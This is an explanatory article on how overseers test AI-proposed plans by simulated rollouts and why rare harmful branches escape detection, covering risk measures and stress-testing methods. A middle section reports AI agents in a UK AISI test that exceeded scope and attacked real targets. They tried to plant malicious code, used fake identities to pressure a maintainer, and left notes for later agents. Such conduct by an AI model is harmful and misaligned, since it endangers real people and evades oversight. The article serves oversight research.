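# Detecting plans whose danger lies in rare branches

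## How sampled rollouts judge a plan, and what they miss

A plan is a set of instructions for what to do at each point, including what to do if particular things happen. AI systems now write plans for people and other machines to follow. The system that proposes a plan is the planner, and the person or system that must approve or reject it is the overseer. When a plan is too long or tangled to assess by reading, the overseer can run it many times in a computer model of the world, with chance events varying from run to run, and look at how the runs end. This is an application of Monte Carlo simulation, a standard technique in engineering and finance.

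Judging a plan by sampled rollouts is reliable when the plan's value depends mostly on common outcomes. It works badly when the harm is in a rare branch, which can be an unlikely chance outcome or a step the plan takes only under an unusual condition. Simulations of such a plan will usually show no harm, so the overseer needs to know how much evidence of safety a set of harmless simulations provides.

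### Plans as trees

We can draw a plan as a tree that forks from a single starting point. At some forks, the plan fixes the next action. At others, called chance nodes, the world determines what happens next, and each possible outcome has a probability. A contingent branch is a part of the plan that applies only if a stated condition holds, such as "if the copy fails its check, restore the old system". Each path from the start to an end point is one complete way things could go. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of the chance outcomes along it, and its value, good or bad, is that of its end point. The plan's expected value is the sum of every path's value multiplied by its probability.

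An overseer can do that sum by hand for a small tree. But twenty two-way chance nodes in a row make 1,048,576 paths, and in a realistic plan nobody has written down the probability at every node. So the overseer samples rollouts instead. A rollout is one simulated run of the plan from start to end, with every chance outcome drawn at random. Plain sampling draws each outcome with its actual probability, so a path with probability 0.01 turns up in about one rollout in a hundred, and the average value of the rollouts approaches the expected value as the number of rollouts grows.

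*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on testing trained agents, represents the outcome of a run as c(x, Z), which equals 1 if the run ends in catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. The tester can choose x, the starting condition, but neither controls nor observes Z, which is all the randomness in the agent and its surroundings. The failure probability p is the average of c over the starting conditions and randomness that the agent will actually meet. Plain sampling estimates p as the fraction of rollouts that failed.

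### The hospital-records plan

Suppose a planner proposes a way to move a hospital's patient records to a new system. The move brings 10 units of benefit. Four safeguards protect the records: a backup copy, an automatic comparison of the old and new databases, a switch that returns staff to the old system, and a technician on call. Each fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The records are lost only if all four fail. That loss, set here at 1,000,000 units, is a catastrophe, meaning an outcome so bad that even a small probability of it can outweigh the plan's ordinary benefit.

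All four fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 units and the benefit is 10 units, so on average the plan leaves the hospital about 90 units worse off.

The overseer does not know these probabilities and can afford 1,000 rollouts. One rollout misses the catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Because the rollouts are independent, all N of them miss it with probability

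(1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, this is 0.905, so about nine times in ten the overseer will see a thousand successful moves and compute an average value of +10.

The remaining cases are hardly more informative. In about 9% of batches, exactly one rollout ends in catastrophe and the average drops to −990. In roughly 0.5%, two or more do, and the average is −1,990 or lower. No batch of 1,000 rollouts can have an average equal to the true value, −90. The estimate is correct on average over many batches, but the overseer has only one.

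For small p, the probability of missing the failure is close to e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the number of runs, N, multiplied by the probability of failure, p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 rollouts is 37%. It falls to 5% at about 30,000 rollouts, thirty times as many as the overseer can run. Even that many would only make it likely that the overseer sees at least one failure, which isn't enough to estimate p well.

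Why does a method that works for so many averages do so badly here? Uesato and colleagues trace the trouble to the spread of possible losses. If every outcome lies within a range of width a, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the sample average does not flatter the plan by more than ε once

n ≥ a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose the hospital's ordinary outcomes varied over a range of 10 units and the overseer wanted this guarantee to within 1 unit at 95% confidence. About 150 rollouts would be enough. Including the catastrophe raises a to roughly 1,000,000, and the required number of rollouts to about 1.5 trillion. Hoeffding's inequality is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer rollouts would suffice in practice, but the number it requires grows with the square of a, so one extreme outcome can remove the assurance that an average normally gives.

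### What a clean record supports

A thousand clean rollouts are still evidence of something. Had the catastrophe's probability been 0.01, the chance of a clean record would have been about 0.004%, so the overseer can dismiss a failure rate that high. The rule of three puts a number on how far this reasoning goes. Ask which failure rate would have produced a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

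Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After N independent runs without a failure, 3/N is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 99% bound is about 4.6/N.

The hospital's overseer can therefore conclude that p is below about 0.003, but that bound is too loose to show that the plan's benefit outweighs its risk. A failure rate of 0.003 would mean an expected loss of 3,000 units, three hundred times the benefit. The plan breaks even at p = 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001, and the overseer would need about 300,000 clean rollouts to lower the upper bound that far.

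The 95% means that if the failure rate were as high as the bound, this many rollouts would include at least one failure 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the plan is safe, which also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand. If an overseer starts out thinking that p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.0001, then 1,000 clean rollouts lower the probability that p is 0.0001 only from 50% to 47.5%, because a plan with that failure rate is almost as likely to produce a clean record as a harmless one.

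Uesato and colleagues note that it takes at least 1/e runs to be confident that a failure rate is below e. Exactly 1/e clean runs give only about 63% confidence, since a plan that fails at rate e would still pass 37% of the time. The conventional 95% takes three times as many runs. Their example is a car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it fails less than once in 100 million miles, and the company must test it over at least that distance to be reasonably confident that it meets this standard. They met the same problem with a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Nobody set the failure rates in these examples to fit the size of the test, but a planner that knew how many runs the overseer could do might.

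### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

The same arithmetic applies at much higher failure rates when there are few runs, as is often the case in tests of AI agents (models that use tools to act over many steps). In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran a security challenge 122 times in total across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

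In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions by AISI's count. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

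Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that count. The table shows how often a smaller test would have found none of these actions, assuming the observed fractions are the true rates.

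| Models | Runs | Affected runs | Chance that one run shows nothing | Chance that twenty runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 92% | 18% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 79% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 97% | 56% |

A single run would most likely have looked clean for any model AISI tried. Twenty runs would almost certainly have included at least one bad run from Mythos 5, but more often than not would have included none from GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled figure of 18% describes a test that draws on the same mixture of seven models, but an evaluator usually wants to know about one model.

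These percentages are rough. One affected run in 35 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%. The other five models had no affected runs in 44 combined. If they share a common rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of nearly 7%. The bound for any single model is higher because each had only some of those runs.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and AISI found that later agents discovered and used them. This kind of dependence makes affected runs cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes a batch of twenty more likely to contain no affected runs, so the figures in the last column of the table are more likely too low than too high. AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, making the task appear impossible within the permitted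 scope, and those runs may well have been riskier than the rest. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Four reasons for a miss

In the cases so far, the overseer missed the danger because it drew too few rollouts. A dangerous plan's rollouts can also all look safe for three other reasons, and drawing more rollouts does little or nothing to address them.

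Sampled rollouts can miss a dangerous branch because it is rare, even when the simulator gives it the correct probability. More sampling can fix this, since about 3/p rollouts give a 95% chance of reaching a branch of probability p at least once. The obstacle is the computation required, much of which can go on getting to the dangerous part of the tree, as one result from the Mythos 5 investigation suggests. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the model from a particular point in the transcript, it began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of theirs. An outcome that looks rare from the start of a task can therefore be the normal outcome from a later point. The 83% is not a general rate, since it describes one point in a run already known to have gone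 wrong.

Rollouts also miss a dangerous step in the plan when the simulation never produces the condition that triggers it. Suppose the hospital's plan includes the instruction "if the link to the regional patient index goes down, rebuild the index from the local copy", and rebuilding it would overwrite thousands of records. The simulator could carry out that step, but its designers assumed that the link never fails, so the catastrophe has probability zero in the simulation. The chance that N rollouts all miss it is (1 − 0)^N, which equals 1 however large N is. To expose the danger, somebody has to notice the condition and make it true by hand in the simulation.

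A simulation cannot reproduce every condition. It cannot, for example, make the people on the other end real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 into simulated replicas of the AISI test. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, where they were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator might dismiss an attack in a replica because the model thought it was in an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. A simulation with no attack is harder to interpret, because a plan or model that behaves well in a replica may still behave differently when the stakes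 are real.

The simulator may also leave out the danger. If the hospital's pharmacy reads allergy data directly from the old database and nobody has included the pharmacy in the simulation, no rollout will show a patient receiving the wrong drug. A simulation can also stop too early. If the plan deletes the old archive ninety days after the move, rollouts that end on day thirty will miss it. In the AISI test, an offline version of the challenge would have contained no real GitHub project and no maintainer to deceive, so no number of runs could have produced the attack that took place. (Leaving the internet open exposed the behaviour but also let the test reach strangers, a risk that a simulated hospital does not pose.) Finding these dangers requires a simulation that includes more or runs longer, and the overseer has to suspect what is missing before anyone can add it.

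This also limits the rule of three, because its bound of 3/N applies to the failure rate inside the simulator. The bound holds in the real world only as far as the simulator resembles the world in the branches that matter, and clean rollouts are no evidence that it does.

Lastly, a rollout can reach the harm without anyone recognising it. The hospital's overseer might score each rollout by counting the records that arrive in the new system. Every record arrives, the score is perfect, and the field for drug allergies is blank in all of them. More sampling helps only if the check sometimes works. If it catches a harmful rollout with probability d, the chance that N rollouts raise no alarm is

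(1 − dp)^N.

The overseer needs twice as many runs if the check catches only half of the harmful rollouts. If the check never catches them, the overseer won't detect the harm however many runs it samples, even if the harm occurs in every one.

AISI came close to this situation. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. The count of 10 runs comes from a later review of all 122, in which staff combined automated scans of the transcripts with expert reading. A different scan might have produced a different count. An overseer can often correct this kind of miss without new simulations, by running a better check on the saved ones. AISI has been doing this since the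 incident, scanning around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

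## Judging by the average, the tail or the worst case

Before estimating anything, the overseer needs a rule for turning a plan's possible outcomes and their probabilities into a decision. The most familiar rule uses the plan's expected value. A more cautious overseer can judge a plan by its worst case, the largest loss that could occur. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these two. It is the average loss over a specified fraction of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. A chance constraint caps the probability of catastrophe, and the overseer may choose any plan that stays under the cap.

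Suppose a second planner proposes another way to move the hospital's records. It is slower, so it brings 8 units of benefit instead of 10, but it has nine independent safeguards instead of four. Each fails with probability 0.1, and the hospital loses the records only if all nine fail, which has a probability of one in a billion. The table gives losses, so a benefit of 10 appears as −10, and leaving the records where they are counts as 0.

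| Rule | Records plan | Rival plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | +90 | −8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | +9,990 | −7.9 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Catastrophe capped at 1 in 100,000 | fails | passes |

The CVaR figures take a little working out. The catastrophe fills only 0.0001 of the records plan's worst 0.01, and ordinary successes make up the other 0.0099. The average is therefore

(0.0001 × 1,000,000 − 0.0099 × 10) / 0.01 ≈ 9,990.

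An overseer can easily miscalculate CVaR by using a definition meant for losses that vary smoothly. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999), Rockafellar and Uryasev defined CVaR as the average of the losses at or above the value at risk (VaR), which is the smallest amount that the loss has a stated probability of not exceeding. The records plan succeeds 99.99% of the time, so its 99% VaR is −10. Every outcome is at or above −10, so this definition averages them all and gives +90. Averaging only the losses strictly above −10 gives 1,000,000. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), avoids both errors with a definition that can split a block of equal outcomes and count only the part that fits in the worst 1%.

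### One run or ten thousand

The case for expected value is strongest when a plan will run many times. If a hospital group used the records plan at 10,000 sites, it should expect about one catastrophe and a total loss of about 900,000 units. The average is roughly what the group would lose per site.

A single hospital is in a different position. It has a 99.99% chance of gaining 10 units and can never experience a loss of 90. If losing the records would close the hospital, it would also have no later gains to offset the loss. One reply is that an overseer who approves thousands of different plans is in the same position as the hospital group, even if each plan runs once. That holds only if the plans fail independently and the overseer can absorb each loss. Another reply is to assign a larger number to an irrecoverable loss, but then the decision depends on a number that is very hard to justify.

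CVaR per run falls when a plan is repeated independently. For one run of the records plan, the worst 1% of outcomes average a loss of 9,990 units. For 10,000 independent runs, the worst 1% of totals average about 4.4 catastrophes each, or a loss of about 430 units per run. With more runs, the figure would fall towards the average loss of 90. The choice between the average and the tail therefore matters most for a plan that runs once, or for many runs that could all fail together. If one software fault disabled the safeguards at every site on the same night, CVaR would stay at 9,990 units per run.

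### Why the worst case cannot rank the two plans

The rival plan's catastrophe is 100,000 times less likely, but both plans have the same worst case. Adding twenty more safeguards to either would not change its worst-case score, and a plan certain to lose 999,999 units would rank above both.

An overseer can judge plans by their worst case without estimating probabilities, so poor estimates cannot mislead them. The rule can also separate plans that differ in how much damage they could do. If a third plan kept a paper archive that limited the loss to 1,000 units, the rule would sensibly favour it. But almost any plan has some catastrophic path with a probability above zero, and so does leaving the records in an ageing system. Whoever draws the tree can also change a plan's score by adding or deleting a single far-fetched path.

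An overseer could ignore outcomes below some probability and judge a plan by the worst of the rest, but the result would depend on how finely the planner had divided the tree. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the records plan's catastrophe counts and the rival's does not, as intended. But suppose the move takes 1,000 minutes, and the planner draws a separate path for each minute in which the last safeguard might fail. The catastrophe becomes 1,000 paths, each with a probability of about 1 in 10 million. All of them fall below the threshold, so the records plan now appears to have no catastrophe, though the hospital is as likely as before to lose its records. Harmless outcomes can be split in the same way. If every path passes through twenty 50-50 chance nodes, each has a probability of about one in a million, and the overseer would have to ignore the whole plan.

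A chance constraint avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the catastrophic paths before comparing them with the threshold. This cap is also practical because the overseer has to decide what counts as a catastrophe but doesn't have to assign a number to how bad it would be.

The main objection is that a cap doesn't account for how bad the catastrophe is. A cap of 1 in 100,000 treats a loss of a million units and a loss of a billion alike. Capping the probability of a loss above some amount is the same as requiring VaR to be no higher than that amount, and Rockafellar and Uryasev criticise VaR for giving no information about how large the losses beyond it might be. The level of the cap also matters a great deal. If the overseer allowed 1 in 1,000, both plans would pass, and the overseer would pick the records plan for its extra 2 units of benefit.

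A cap on each plan's chance of catastrophe can also fail to limit the total risk. Take two independent plans, each with a 0.8% chance of catastrophe, and a cap of 1%. Each passes alone, but the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is about 1.6%, so the same two plans submitted as one would fail. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a risk measure should have. One of them rules out this problem by requiring that the risk of two positions held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks. CVaR has all four properties and VaR does not. An overseer who prefers a cap can reduce the problem by applying it to the combined risk of everything approved over a period, since a cap of 1 in 100,000 per run still allows a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 runs.

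### An opponent who can change the probabilities

Another way to restrict the worst case is to keep every outcome but limit how likely the overseer must assume each one is. The overseer imagines an opponent who can change the probabilities at the chance nodes, within stated limits, and judges the plan by the highest expected loss the opponent can cause.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) gives each state and action a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. The decision maker commits to a plan, and an adversary who has seen it picks the probabilities within those sets under which the plan performs worst. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) describes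 a similar game against nature and shows how to calculate a given plan's worst-case value by working backwards from its end.

Suppose the overseer knows only that each of the hospital's safeguards fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The opponent will choose 0.2 every time. Once three safeguards have failed, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000,000 − 0.8 × 10 = 199,992. One step earlier it is 0.2 × 199,992 − 0.8 × 10, or about 39,990. Two more steps back, it is about 7,990 and then 1,590 at the start of the plan. Doubling each safeguard's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the probability of catastrophe by sixteen. If every safeguard failed at the lowest rate, 0.05, the plan would have an expected gain of nearly 4 units, so the overseer's range is wide enough to include both expected gains and expected losses. The rival plan is much less sensitive to the failure rate. Even if each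 of its nine safeguards fails with probability 0.2, its expected loss is about −7.5.

This method is attractive because the probabilities in a real plan are estimates, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's calculation takes little more computation than the ordinary one. Its weakness is that the results depend heavily on how the limits on those probabilities are set. Iyengar derives them from confidence regions, the ranges of values that are plausible given past data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) also uses past observations, to build a region that contains the true parameters with a probability chosen in advance. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that separate intervals for each probability can represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to very cautious plans. They prefer limits based on how well each set of probabilities fits the data.

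If the only data are 1,000 clean rollouts, requiring the opponent to fit the data does little to help the overseer. At 95% confidence, the opponent may set the probability of catastrophe as high as 0.003, the bound from the rule of three. A thousand rollouts of the rival would almost certainly be clean too, giving the same bound. The worst expected loss is then about 3,000 units for either plan, and the records plan scores slightly better because its benefit is larger.

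In Iyengar's model, the opponent's choice of probabilities at one point doesn't restrict its choices at later points, a condition called rectangularity. This can give the opponent too much freedom. A busy night at the hospital might make the backup more likely to fail but also mean that more technicians are on site. A rectangular opponent can assume a busy night when the backup runs and a quiet one when the technician's phone rings. Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption is not always appropriate, but it allows the step-by-step calculation. Without it, the general problem is NP-hard, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues point out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time.

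### How CVaR joins the average to the worst case

CVaR at level a is the average loss over the worst fraction a of outcomes. It is also a restricted worst case, because it equals the highest expected loss an opponent can cause by changing the outcomes' probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/a.

To prove this, we number the outcomes from worst to best, with actual probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and losses z₁, z₂ and so on. The opponent replaces each pᵢ with a new probability qᵢ to make the expected loss, the sum of qᵢzᵢ, as large as possible. The new probabilities must add up to 1, and no qᵢ may exceed pᵢ/a.

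Moving probability from a smaller loss to a larger one never lowers that sum. The opponent should therefore raise the worst outcome to its limit, p₁/a, then the next worst to p₂/a, and continue until the new probabilities add up to 1. At that point the actual probabilities of the outcomes used add up to a, because dividing them by a gives 1. The last outcome may be only partly used, which is where the definition splits a block. The expected loss is now

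(1/a) × (the sum of pᵢzᵢ over the worst fraction a),

and this is the average loss over the worst fraction a.

For the records plan at a = 0.01, the opponent can multiply the catastrophe's probability by 100, from 0.0001 to 0.01. The expected loss becomes 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 10, again about 9,990. Changing a moves the overseer between judging by the average and judging by the worst case.

| Worst fraction, a | Largest multiplier, 1/a | Records plan | Rival plan |
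|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1 | +90 | −8 |
| 1% | 100 | +9,990 | −7.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | +2 |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the multiplier is capped at 1, the opponent can't raise any probability, and so can't lower any either, because the total must stay at 1. CVaR is then the expected loss. As the level a shrinks, the cap rises until the opponent can make the catastrophe certain. But multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so the opponent can affect only events with nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. If the link to the patient index never fails in the hospital's simulator, CVaR will not reveal the danger in the branch where it does fail, at any level.

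Chow and colleagues extend the equivalence to plans with many steps. Their opponent may change the probabilities at every chance node, but the product of the multipliers along any complete path must be at most 1/a. At a = 0.01, the opponent could make two of the hospital's safeguards certain to fail by multiplying 0.1 by 10 twice. That would reach the limit of 100, so the opponent could not also raise the failure probabilities of the other two, and the catastrophe's probability would be 0.01, as before. An opponent with a separate limit of 10 at each safeguard could make all four fail and cause the full loss of 1,000,000. Chow and colleagues consider their version much less conservative for this reason.

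The way the overseer limits the opponent matters as much as how tight the limit is. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) also studies entropic value at risk, which limits the opponent to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), of at most −ln a. With a = 0.01 the limit is 4.6, and the opponent can raise the probability of catastrophe to about 0.57 in the records plan and 0.25 in the rival, for expected losses of roughly 570,000 and 250,000. The rival ranks higher, as it should, but an overseer using this rule would reject both. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier qᵢ/pᵢ, so the opponent can make a very rare outcome common almost as easily as a fairly rare one.

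An overseer can also combine the two kinds of caution. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) defines robust CVaR as the worst CVaR over a set of possible probabilities. If each safeguard's probability of failing may be as high as 0.2, the records plan's robust CVaR over the worst 1% is about 160,000 and the rival's is about 43. Because the rival's figure is above zero, the overseer would turn that plan down, even though it is better than doing nothing on either test alone.

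### The case against the tail

CVaR accounts for both the size of a catastrophe and its probability, and splitting a branch doesn't change it. But the overseer has to choose the level a, and can't derive the right one for a hospital from the mathematics. The choice can change the verdict. In the table, the rival is acceptable at 1% and narrowly unacceptable at 0.01%.

CVaR also ignores every outcome outside the chosen worst fraction. If that fraction is 1%, a plan that gains 8 units in its worst 1% of outcomes and 1,000 in all the others scores the same as a plan that always gains 8. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes a related fault in Chow and colleagues' method. Where the opponent has reduced a branch's probability to zero, the method plans for the worst possible outcome in that branch, even though taking more risk there would not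 worsen the plan's CVaR. The proposed remedy is to find the best achievable CVaR first, then improve the average while keeping that CVaR.

A harder problem is that CVaR can favour one action at the start of a plan and another when the time comes to take it. Suppose, leaving out the four-safeguard catastrophe, that the copied database fails its check in 1% of runs and all other runs succeed. After a failed check, the technician can restore the old system, which loses 100 units, or attempt a repair, which causes no loss 95% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise. At the start, the failed checks are the worst 1% of outcomes. The average loss across them is 100 units with restoring and 50 with repairing, so the overseer approves a plan to repair. Once the check has failed, the average loss in the worst 1% of the remaining outcomes is 100 units with restoring and 1,000 with repairing. An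 overseer who applies the same rule at this point will reject the approved repair, although nothing unexpected has happened.

This inconsistency makes it hard to search for the plan with the best CVaR. Chow and colleagues proposed searching step by step while keeping track of the current risk level, and several later methods built on theirs. Hau and colleagues found a small counterexample in which the procedure fails however finely it divides the risk levels. A real planner has to commit to a plan before the opponent changes the probabilities, but the step-by-step search picks the best action for each change the opponent might make, which uses information the planner won't have. The overseer usually has to evaluate a fixed plan whose actions don't depend on the opponent's choices, and the calculation is still correct for that.

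Godbout and Durand traced the failure to conflicts between the risk levels that different steps of the calculation assign, and showed that the resulting score can make a plan look safer than it is. They also constructed a case in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level. They recommend training a policy for a particular level, so an overseer who wants a planner to minimise CVaR should choose the level before training begins.

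### What the overseer has to estimate

To apply expected value, the overseer needs the probability and size of every loss large enough to affect the average. CVaR requires the same information about the tail. A chance constraint requires only the total probability of catastrophe, and a worst-case criterion requires only the size of the largest possible loss. The next table shows how many clean rollouts the overseer would need to clear the rival plan at 95% confidence, if the overseer already knows that no loss exceeds 1,000,000 units.

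| Rule | Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | Clean rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8 in a million | 375,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 8 in 100 million | 37.5 million |
| Cap of 1 in 100,000 | 10 in a million | 300,000 |
| Worst case | 0 | no number is enough |

If plans are judged by expected value, the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is the one at which a plan and its rival have equal expected value. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 1% averages only the worst 1% of outcomes, which multiplies the weight of a rare catastrophe by 100. The highest acceptable probability is then 100 times smaller, and checking it takes 100 times as many rollouts. If plans are judged by their worst case, sampling can show that a catastrophe is possible but can't rule one out.

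Measuring how bad a plan is also takes many rollouts. The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by the true value, and for a rare event with probability p, it is about 1/√(Np) after N rollouts of plain sampling. For the records plan's catastrophe, reducing this error to 10% takes about a million rollouts, and the estimates of expected harm and CVaR are no more accurate than that. With 1,000 rollouts, the overseer would estimate CVaR at 1% by averaging the ten worst results. The true value is 9,990, but about nine times in ten all ten results are successes and the estimate is −10. If one is a catastrophe, the estimate is about 100,000.

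The robust approach needs limits on the probabilities at each chance node, and the overseer may be able to get them with far less testing by testing the safeguards one at a time. If the budget of 1,000 allows 250 tests of each of the four safeguards, and about a tenth of the tests fail, the 95% interval for each failure rate is roughly 0.063 to 0.137. Even if every rate is at the bottom of its interval, the records plan loses about 6 units on average, so the overseer can reject it. Dividing the same budget among the rival's nine safeguards gives wider intervals, with an upper end near 0.156, but even if every rate is that high, the rival still gains about 7.9 units on average.

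These tests rank the plans correctly with a small fraction of the effort, but only if the safeguards are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a power failure disables all nine at once. The rival's expected loss is then about +92, slightly worse than the records plan's, and testing the safeguards separately would not reveal this.

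## Searching for the dangerous branch

Plain rollouts would seldom include such a power failure either, because they sample events in proportion to their likelihood, as Lipkis and Agogino note in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023). An overseer can instead switch off the power in the simulator and watch what happens when the plan runs. The search can start with the conditions written in the plan and then move on to chance events that it leaves out.

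### Forcing each condition to hold

The overseer lists the conditions on the plan's contingent branches. For each condition, the overseer makes it true in the simulator and runs the plan several times. A condition's probability does not matter at this stage.

Suppose the hospital's plan contains 100 conditions, each with a probability of 0.00001 per run. The chance that 1,000 plain rollouts reach a particular one is

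1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.01.

On average, the whole batch would reach just one of the hundred conditions. Forcing also uses 1,000 rollouts but gives ten to each condition. The table shows how often each method misses the harm in a particular branch.

| How often harm follows the condition | Missed by 1,000 plain rollouts | Missed by ten forced rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 99% | never |
| Half the time | 99.5% | 0.1% |
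| One time in ten | 99.9% | 35% |
| One time in a hundred | 99.99% | 90% |

Plain sampling would need about a million rollouts to reach one condition ten times. Ten visits are too few if the condition seldom leads to harm, so the overseer should give more of the budget to branches that take an irreversible action, such as deleting an archive.

Some harms happen only when several conditions hold at once. If the overseer forces just one of the hospital's four safeguards to fail, the other three still protect the records 99.9% of the time, and 1,000 such rollouts have a 37% chance of missing the catastrophe. But four safeguards have only 16 combinations of working and failing, so the overseer can run each combination about 60 times. The records will be lost in every run where all four fail. The rival plan's nine safeguards have 512 combinations, so 1,000 rollouts allow fewer than two runs of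 each. A hundred conditions have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

One shortcut is to force a random half of the conditions to hold in each rollout. Both conditions in any given pair then hold in about a quarter of the rollouts. But many of these random sets will contain contradictory conditions, and a condition that stops the plan early will hide whatever would have come later.

The overseer can quickly force a condition by marking the backup as failed, but simulating a cause of the failure, such as a flood in the server room, is more informative because the flood would damage other things too. If the forced state could never occur, such as a database that is offline and still accepting new records, any harm that follows may be an artefact of the simulation.

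### Branch coverage and symbolic execution

Software testers have long had the same problem with code that rarely runs. One measure they use is branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests have followed, counting both the "yes" and the "no" side of each condition. Even full branch coverage can miss a failure that requires a particular combination of branches. For example, the backup and the database comparison might fail in one rollout, and the switch and the technician in another. If the plan checks all four safeguards every time, these two rollouts cover both sides of every check, but neither loses any records.

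Symbolic execution can find the combinations of inputs that lead to a particular step. The tool treats a program's inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions for following each path. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all of a path's conditions. If the hospital's plan deletes the backup when fewer than 50 records are unmatched and the backup is more than 24 hours old, the solver might return 0 unmatched records and a backup 25 hours old. The overseer can then simulate that case. The tool can drop a path that requires both fewer than 50 unmatched records and more than 200, because no number satisfies both conditions. The search does not depend on how probable a path is. *Automatically Assessing Vulnerabilities Discovered by Compositional Analysis* (2018) credits the technique with reaching edge cases in which random testing had failed to find potential vulnerabilities.

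The main difficulty with symbolic execution is the number of paths. The tool may split at every branch, so the count can grow exponentially, and *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains that a loop whose length depends on an unknown input can produce infinitely many. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) identifies solving the conditions as the largest bottleneck. As a partial remedy, it describes following an actual run of the program and concentrating on paths likely to reach vulnerable code. *Empc* (2025) instead picks a small set of paths that together cover the code, but acknowledges that symbolic execution often fails on large real-world programs.

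If a plan is written in ordinary language, a solver cannot work out when a condition such as "if the staff seem overwhelmed" holds until somebody defines it. A planner could also hide a condition in code that nobody can read.

### Handing the chance nodes to an opponent

A list of the plan's conditions won't include a power failure if the planner never thought of one. To find such dangers, the overseer can let a program choose the chance outcomes. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the program acts as an opponent and searches for the most likely path from the start of a simulation to a failure. It picks the outcomes at the chance nodes and loses some reward for each unlikely one, but unlike the opponent in the robust calculation, it doesn't change the probabilities.

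*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a Markov decision process. The state is everything the simulator tracks, such as which records have moved and which safeguards have failed. If the simulator doesn't expose this information, the opponent can use the sequence of random seeds it has chosen so far as the state. Each seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random draws, so replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run.

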